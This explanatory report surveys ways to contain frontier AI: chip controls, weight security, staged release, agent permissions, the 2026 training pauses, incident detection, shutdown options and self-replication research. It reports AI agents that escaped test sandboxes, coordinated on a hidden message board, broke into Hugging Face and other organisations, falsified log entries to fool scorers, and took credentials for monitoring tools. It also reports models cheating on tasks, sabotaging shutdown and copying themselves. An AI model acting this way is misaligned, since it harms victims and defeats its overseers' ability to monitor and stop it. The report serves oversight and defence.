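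In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exports of advanced chips. Nvidia said in December that it had built location software that customers could choose to install, but Congress had not passed the bill by the end of the year, and no US law required the checks at that point. Hendrycks and colleagues class the change to a chip's built-in software as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They consider it much messier to enforce export controls, share reports of suspicious shipments with allies and verify that owners have scrapped their old chips.

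### Theft: protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels for weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
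| 2 | A professional who takes an easy opportunity | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

To reach a higher security level, a developer keeps fewer copies of the model's weights, gives fewer people access to them, and checks its own staff as well as outsiders. At level 5, the highest, it isolates the machines that hold the weights from almost everything else. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need government help to do so.

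A developer can make a model harder to steal with a simple limit on how fast data can leave its network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same theft takes about 18 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The cap does not prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

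Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using limits of this kind. It designed its protections at the time to stop most non-state attackers, roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. UA.News reports that in 2026 the company moved its sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began replacing outside software components with its own. OpenAI encrypts checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Its announcements of August and September 2026 list controls but do not name the class of attacker these should stop, so the controls are hard to place on RAND's scale.

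Outside checks are a better guide to how many flaws remain than a count of repaired ones, though there have been few. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

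RAND's levels may also overstate a developer's security more each year. RAND defines attackers by how many people and how much money they have, but a small group with a model that can find zero-day exploits unaided might do what once took a much larger team. A developer that had reached level 3 in 2024 and changed nothing since would probably be less secure now.

### How far AI resembles fissile material

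Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling AI chips could now serve a similar purpose to securing uranium, which allowed states to regulate it, negotiate treaties over it and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison works well for building a model, because chips and uranium are both physical and hard to produce. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

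The critical mass of uranium depends on physics and doesn't change, so inspectors can use the same threshold indefinitely. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. But the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given capability falls as chips and training methods improve, so a strict limit may become lax within a few years. Chips are also sold in huge numbers for ordinary uses, and they emit no radiation that customs officers could detect.

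The comparison with uranium fails for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inspector can discover a uranium theft by weighing what remains, but checking the stored weights would not reveal that someone had copied them. Stolen uranium can also be recovered, while the owner of stolen weights can never be certain that the thief has deleted every copy.

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it. The two terabytes in the example above would fit in the memory of 15 H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, so two standard eight-chip servers would be enough. Officials who track chips might notice somebody assembling 50,000 of them but would be unlikely to notice 16. Chip controls can therefore do more to prevent a new developer from building a dangerous model than to stop a thief from using a stolen one.

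### Release: tests and staged access

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, and Astra scored 100 percent. The training data might have contained some of the answers, so staff built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws that no one had given it. Human experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

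OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The company judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model even if it had reached that threshold, and it staged access to the most dangerous abilities. Ordinary customers received a version meant to refuse advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. If the plan works, defenders will have some time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

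How well this holds depends partly on how reliably the model refuses forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. For Sol it would be over 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation still shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. Its other safeguards include automatic classifiers that look for abuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

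OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including defensive security work. Staged access also requires the developer to keep the weights private, since a developer that publishes them cannot control who uses which feature.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative. It gave the model some of the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and placed tempting targets nearby that the model could break into instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A good result for one version may not carry over to the next. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according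 to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Use: context, affordances and permissions

An organisation that deploys an AI model can limit what the model can affect. The *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for doing this. It concentrates on the system's surroundings because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies inside a model lead to loss of control. A power company, for example, can decide whether to connect an agent to its control network without knowing which abilities and tendencies those are.

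Suppose the company wants an agent to schedule maintenance. It first considers the deployment context, meaning the task and its setting. Stix and colleagues would class critical infrastructure as high-stakes, along with military uses and AI research. The company should then work out how an error could spread to connected systems, and have people try to provoke such failures before the agent starts work.

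The company next considers the agent's affordances, the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world. The agent needs the maintenance calendar and perhaps an email account. It doesn't need a connection to the switches that control the grid, so the company leaves that out. Staff then list everything the agent could do with each remaining affordance, including harmful things.

Permissions are authorisations to use those affordances. The agent might be allowed to read the calendar and propose changes for a human to approve. This follows the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly capable agent might persuade poorly informed staff to grant it more access than it needs, which is less of a concern with ordinary software.

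The framework is cheap to adopt and requires no new science. Nobody knows how much it would reduce the risk, and Stix and colleagues deliberately give no estimate. They expect organisations to keep widening what their agents can do, because each restriction makes the agents somewhat less useful and competitors will be tempted to drop it. They think the limits would have to stay in place indefinitely, because even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction. The framework offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker with their own copy of a model will give it every permission they can.

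Limits of this kind are also only as strong as the software that enforces them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI barred its frontier training runs from the internet. It tested the barriers by having teams of agents try to break out, and some reached the live internet through software flaws and badly configured services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and found no easy way for agents to get out while evading its monitors.

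### The pauses of 2026

The first halts came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the workloads one by one and restarted the safe ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the longer halts that followed.

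The table below sets these halts beside those that came later in the year.

| Developer and start | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
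| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on Astra below the new security standard | Until each workload met the standard | Work on Astra that already met it |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Models already on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale internal research |

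Other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's two-week halt to training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it covered evaluation and tool use as well as training, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

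OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, but did not announce this until 23 October, The Straits Times reports. Rivals or governments who wanted to match a pause would need to know when it ended, so a delay like this would be a serious defect in any joint arrangement.

The episodes show that a large developer can stop its most valuable training within days and later restart it, and that developers can use the time to find and repair faults. But OpenAI had already spent two weeks in the summer strengthening its research environments. About a month after it announced those improvements, an agent still reached the internet through a configuration error, and engineers needed a second halt to look for faults.

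Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, with over a hundred more employees to follow. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had suspended public releases of new frontier models.

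None of these halts tested the hardest case, in which a developer concludes that it cannot make a model safe and has to abandon it while competitors continue. Each time, the developer itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

### What if rivals don't stop?

A common objection to pauses is that a careful developer gives up its lead to a less careful one. In August, OpenAI had halted some training, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic announced the delay to its next model on 30 November, more than three months after OpenAI had reported its halt. It is unclear whether OpenAI's example influenced Anthropic.

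A company that stops training alone can still lose much of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Safeguards also take computing power after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, and a rival without such monitoring could use that power to build a better model.

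Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses cannot change the race between states. They expect governments to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Such a threat might deter a reckless project without any agreement. It could also start a war if one state misjudged what another was building, and it would not stop an undetected project.

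The other reply is that people can prepare to coordinate before they need to. Competing developers could agree on the same thresholds and let outside evaluators confirm that a halt has begun or ended. Governments could use chip records to look for large undeclared training runs. Amodei himself calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants US federal law to block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company has asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, by making developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. A rule that binds every American developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but only against other American developers.

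Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that the model cannot immediately speed up the development of its successor. Its chief executive, Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. If that is right, a rule that also bound Anthropic's rivals could make the longer wait practical.

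## Can an AI system be caught and shut down while its developer still controls the hardware?

Even if the limits on training, storage and use all fail, a developer can still stop a model, because it runs on machines the developer owns or rents. But the developer first has to notice that something is wrong. In the incidents of 2026, developers took days to months to notice, and then hours or days to stop the systems.

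### How developers notice

Developers learn of dangerous behaviour mainly from activity logs, automated monitors and victims.

An activity log records what an agent did, such as the commands it ran and the network connections it tried to make. Developers also keep transcripts, which include the agent's chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts). Investigators need these records to reconstruct an incident. But the records can reveal a problem only after a person or a program reads them, and a large developer's agents produce far more text than its staff can read.

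An agent with enough access might also tamper with its own log. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of these transcripts. The changes METR found were small experiments, meant to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless METR's transcripts came from a different record. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping its logs on a machine that the agents can't reach.

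Automated monitors check activity as it happens and alert staff. Some look for unusual network traffic, and others are AI models that read an agent's chain of thought for signs that it plans to cheat or break out. The agents that METR studied would have been easy to catch this way because they discussed their plans openly. METR thinks one reason for this openness may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. A model that had learned to keep its plans out of its chain of thought would be harder to catch.

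Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day, ten of which do something dangerous, and its monitor flags 99 percent of the dangerous runs and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The monitor will flag about 10 dangerous runs and 100 harmless ones, so only one alert in eleven is real. Reviewing each alert for half an hour would take staff 55 hours a day. A less sensitive monitor would save time but miss more of the dangerous runs.

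Victims can reveal an incident that the developer's own systems missed, but they first have to notice the intrusion and work out whom to call. Hugging Face reported an attack by AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) but did not know whose model the agents ran on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the tests without the safeguards in its customer products, on machines that should have had no internet access. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they ran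 code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the agents earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitor detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Their decision is easier to understand because a scan may look like part of an agent's job in such a test. But agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal system the day before.

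On 5 July, responders discovered the intrusion after heavy agent traffic knocked out that system. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials (passwords and digital keys) and built a replacement. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the replacement went online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

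The attack ended without any intervention by OpenAI. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified, and activity fell. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Its monitoring system, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts, had detected the intrusion. Staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

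In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the blogger skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the intruders spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Much of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, so weekend cover may have been a weakness.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

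OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while investigating something else. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitor reported unusual activity in the company's internal systems, which agents were now attacking. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and one agent solved its assigned task at 17:34.

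On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI and Hugging Face then realised, nine days after the attack began, that they were probably investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

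The clean-up took longer than the initial stop. Responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every run of the model family involved and locked away its weights. They later found another version of the model that they had missed and shut it down on 29 July, so a developer that controls its hardware may still not know everything that is running on it.

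OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. However, OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack, and catching a familiar kind of misbehaviour is easier than catching a new one. METR did not check OpenAI's response because the two had agreed to leave it out of the investigation, so the account of the shutdown comes from OpenAI's own report.

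### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI took much longer to discover an incident in Australia. On 18 June, one of its agents opened non-public files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, too late to prevent it, and could only find out what the agent had opened and warn the government. The Australian government learned of the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

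*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. Staff soon found signs that models had reached the internet, and they stopped all cyber tests the same day. By the next day they had identified three organisations whose systems Claude models had broken into. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner had believed that the test machines were offline, and Anthropic had told the models so.

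The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real computers. Anthropic paused some training after the incidents, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

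The table compares the delays.

| Incident | Start | Developer learned of its role | Delay | Further delay before the victim learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | None |
| Australian Medicare | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days or more |

A legal duty to report incidents could shorten the final delay, but the longer delay came from not knowing about them. These cases were not isolated. METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by the agents of large AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents acted against their users' wishes, some escaped from a test and some made up their results. The count includes only discovered incidents.

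### Six ways to stop a system

A developer that knows about a problem can respond in several ways, from cancelling a password to cutting power to a building. The times below are rough estimates, measured from the decision to act. They are based on the events of 2026 where possible and otherwise on ordinary computing practice.

| Step | Speed | Authority needed | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Minutes for each known credential | Security staff on call, or the company that issued the credential | Other programs that share the credential stop working |
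| Remove tool access | Minutes to hours | Whoever runs the network, or the customer who deployed the agent | Agents can still write text but can't carry out tasks |
| Limit or suspend accounts | Minutes | The developer's abuse team, under its terms of service | High for anyone suspended by mistake, none for others |
| Restore an earlier model | Hours to a day | Senior product managers | Newer abilities disappear, and software that relies on them may fail |
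| Stop the service | Hours to a day | Top executives or a government | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |
| Cut power to the data centre | Seconds at one site | The site's operator, usually on orders from senior managers | Other services at the site fail too, and restarting may take days |

Revoking an AI agent's credentials does little harm to anyone else, so responders can do it before they fully understand an incident. But they can revoke only the credentials they know about. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, and by 13 July agents had administrator access again. If an agent has stolen credentials from another company, that company has to revoke them.

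Removing tools is more thorough. An agent that cannot run code or use a network may still write something harmful, but it can't break into a server by itself. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing traffic from its research agents' isolated environments and removed the shared system that the agents had misused. The block also disconnected harmless research projects. Customers using a commercial agent can remove its tools without waiting for the developer, provided they are monitoring it.

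Suspending an account works best against misuse, when a customer gives an agent harmful instructions. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, the developers were running the agents themselves, so there was no such customer. Restrictions can also block people who are investigating an attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the commercial AI models they used blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

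Willis and colleagues insisted that people should be able to restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and moving everyone back to the previous version took about a day. Restoring an older model only helps if it doesn't have the same fault. In the Anthropic incidents, the oldest model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after identifying the target as real, while the newest stopped on its own at that point. Going back to Opus 4.7 would therefore have been a poor remedy, although Anthropic warns that these isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

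The clearest test of shutting down a whole service was a government order, not a runaway model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and that Anthropic had shut off both models by the following day.

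The stop was quick but much broader than the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that Anthropic disabled the models for every customer instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 therefore faced interruptions even if all their users were American. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in both the cybersecurity and tech industries. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which presumably reduced the disruption. A developer with only one model, or with a fault common to all its models, would have had no substitute to offer.

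Restarting took much longer than stopping. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce. Unless the parties agree in advance on the conditions for restarting, customers may have to wait for a negotiation to end, and a developer that expects such a wait will be more reluctant to stop voluntarily.

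Cutting the power is the last resort while a developer still controls the hardware. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators to keep their machines running when the grid fails, so operators have to disconnect those too. Some sites have an emergency switch that does this, intended for fires and electrical accidents. The chips stop computing almost at once, but the weights remain on the disks, and scheduling software may restart the same jobs when the power returns. Large developers also spread their models over several sites, some of which belong to cloud companies, so several firms might have to act together. None of the incidents described here reached this stage. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop the tests with software commands, and switching off a building would mainly have added to the damage.

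Responders can take the steps in a different order. If they can't tell how far an intrusion has gone, they may do better to stop everything, then restart harmless work one piece at a time.

### The comparison with a nuclear reactor

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is called a scram. In a common design, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If a measurement such as pressure or neutron level crosses a set limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods, so the system fails safe. Several sensors measure each quantity, and often two out of four must agree, so one faulty sensor can neither trigger nor prevent a shutdown. Operators regularly test the sensors and switches, and time the rods' fall after refuelling.

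Even this system failed on 25 February 1983, when the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled for a shutdown but both circuit breakers that should have released the rods stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment, and nobody recognised the fault.

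A reactor scram is engineered, automatic and regularly tested. AI developers' means of shutdown are only partly engineered, and are neither automatic nor regularly tested. Developers can use a command to end any run they know about, but in August 2026 OpenAI was still developing a tool to let responders find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. Without such a tool, responders can miss a copy, as they did until 29 July.

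Shutdown is still mostly a human decision. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responded. An hour would be much better than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but agents can do a lot in an hour. In July, more than 50 of them found the message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

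OpenAI plans to check regularly whether its barriers and alarms work, but its published plan includes no timed shutdown drill to measure how long staff take to find and stop every copy of a model. Such a drill would be easy to run on a harmless model.

Some of the differences between reactors and AI systems are not just a matter of engineering effort. Reactor designers know which quantities to measure and what range is safe, whereas an AI monitor has to judge whether a plan or an action looks dangerous. Reactor protection is also largely independent of the equipment that runs the plant, whereas OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool, which could in principle help an agent interfere with the monitoring. Finally, a reactor cannot act to prevent its own shutdown, but in laboratory tests some AI models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when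 instructed to allow the shutdown. The controls therefore need to run on separate machines that the agents they might have to stop cannot access.

A reactor or an AI agent can remain dangerous after it is shut down. Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's core after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted. A halted agent may leave behind stolen passwords, hidden accounts or a malicious software package that people are still downloading. Responders need the agent's logs to find these.

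The main argument against automatic shutdown is the harm a false alarm could do. For a service with millions of users, that harm is serious, so a person should probably make the decision unless the danger is extreme. An internal test has no customers, so stopping one by mistake only wastes some computing time and inconveniences a few researchers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude models that broke into the three organisations were all running in internal tests. Developers could automate shutdown for tests first, then use the record of false alarms to decide whether it is reliable enough for their products.

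## What could stop an AI system that has spread beyond its developer?

A developer can set its own tests to shut down automatically because it controls the machines they run on. It doesn't control copies running on other people's machines, and it may not know where those copies are. Stopping them requires either the cooperation of the machines' owners or a way to act on the machines without the owners' help.

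How hard the system is to stop depends on which parts of it have spread. An AI agent consists of a model and the software that connects it to tools. If only the software has spread, every copy still needs the developer's servers to run the model, so the developer can stop them all by refusing their requests. If the model's weights have spread too, each copy can run without the developer.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but that full escape remains hypothetical. The evidence on how to stop an escaped system therefore comes from laboratory tests, older computer worms and argument.

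### Nobody can recall published weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because the weights are a file that anyone who downloads it can copy. The developer can delete its own copy, and a platform such as Hugging Face can take down the download page, but everyone who already has the file can still run it and pass it on. If the developer discovers a fault, it can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

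The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also warns that people can remove the safeguards from published models quickly and cheaply. It estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available to anyone within a year, and no later decision by a developer or government will fully reverse this.

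Publishing a model's weights also makes a spreading system harder to contain, because it can download them again from a public site instead of having to carry them to each new machine. Platforms could block these downloads in an emergency, which would slow the spread until the system found the weights somewhere else.

### Can models copy themselves?

UK AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. In one task, an agent has to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass a financial service's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

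UK AISI's replication benchmark covers four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The tasks are separate and simplified, and some use simulated payment services and cloud providers. In a real escape, a system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each stage would get through all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴) if the stages were independent, and the models tested did worse at the later stages than at the early ones. UK AISI uses the benchmark mainly to rule replication out, because a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, while one that can do them all might still fail in a real attempt.

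In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by telling each agent to break into a deliberately weak server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so the table also shows the rate across all runs.

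| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% | 27% |

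The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied an open-weight model's weights. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine with a single instruction and copied itself to three more in 2 hours 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents.

The targets were much easier than real ones because each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agent knew its address. Experts thought it was too soon to panic, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, released nine months later, is harder to dismiss because both models faced the same easy server.

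A model that can replicate will not necessarily try to. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the time of its report. Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In those tests a person gave the model the goal, and a criminal could do the same, so the lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about rogue AI but not about misuse.

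### The hardware limit

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding enough vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Qwen3.6-27B's 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit in the memory of one data-centre chip, but a cheap television box may have only 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated for Anthropic whether small models could spread across household devices. They found that a model with 9 billion weights could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also connected 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a larger model across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that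 doesn't need data centers*. If breaking into the next device required 100,000 tokens of planning and commands, producing them at that speed would take about three days.

In another experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 installed a small model on simulated devices across a network from which the researchers had removed some security measures. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up over a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and directed everything from there. Switching off that server would have ended the spread. Tom's Hardware points out that the models that can complete the sequence are too large for the devices.

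Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. This projection applies only to performance on a simplified network. The experiments also did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

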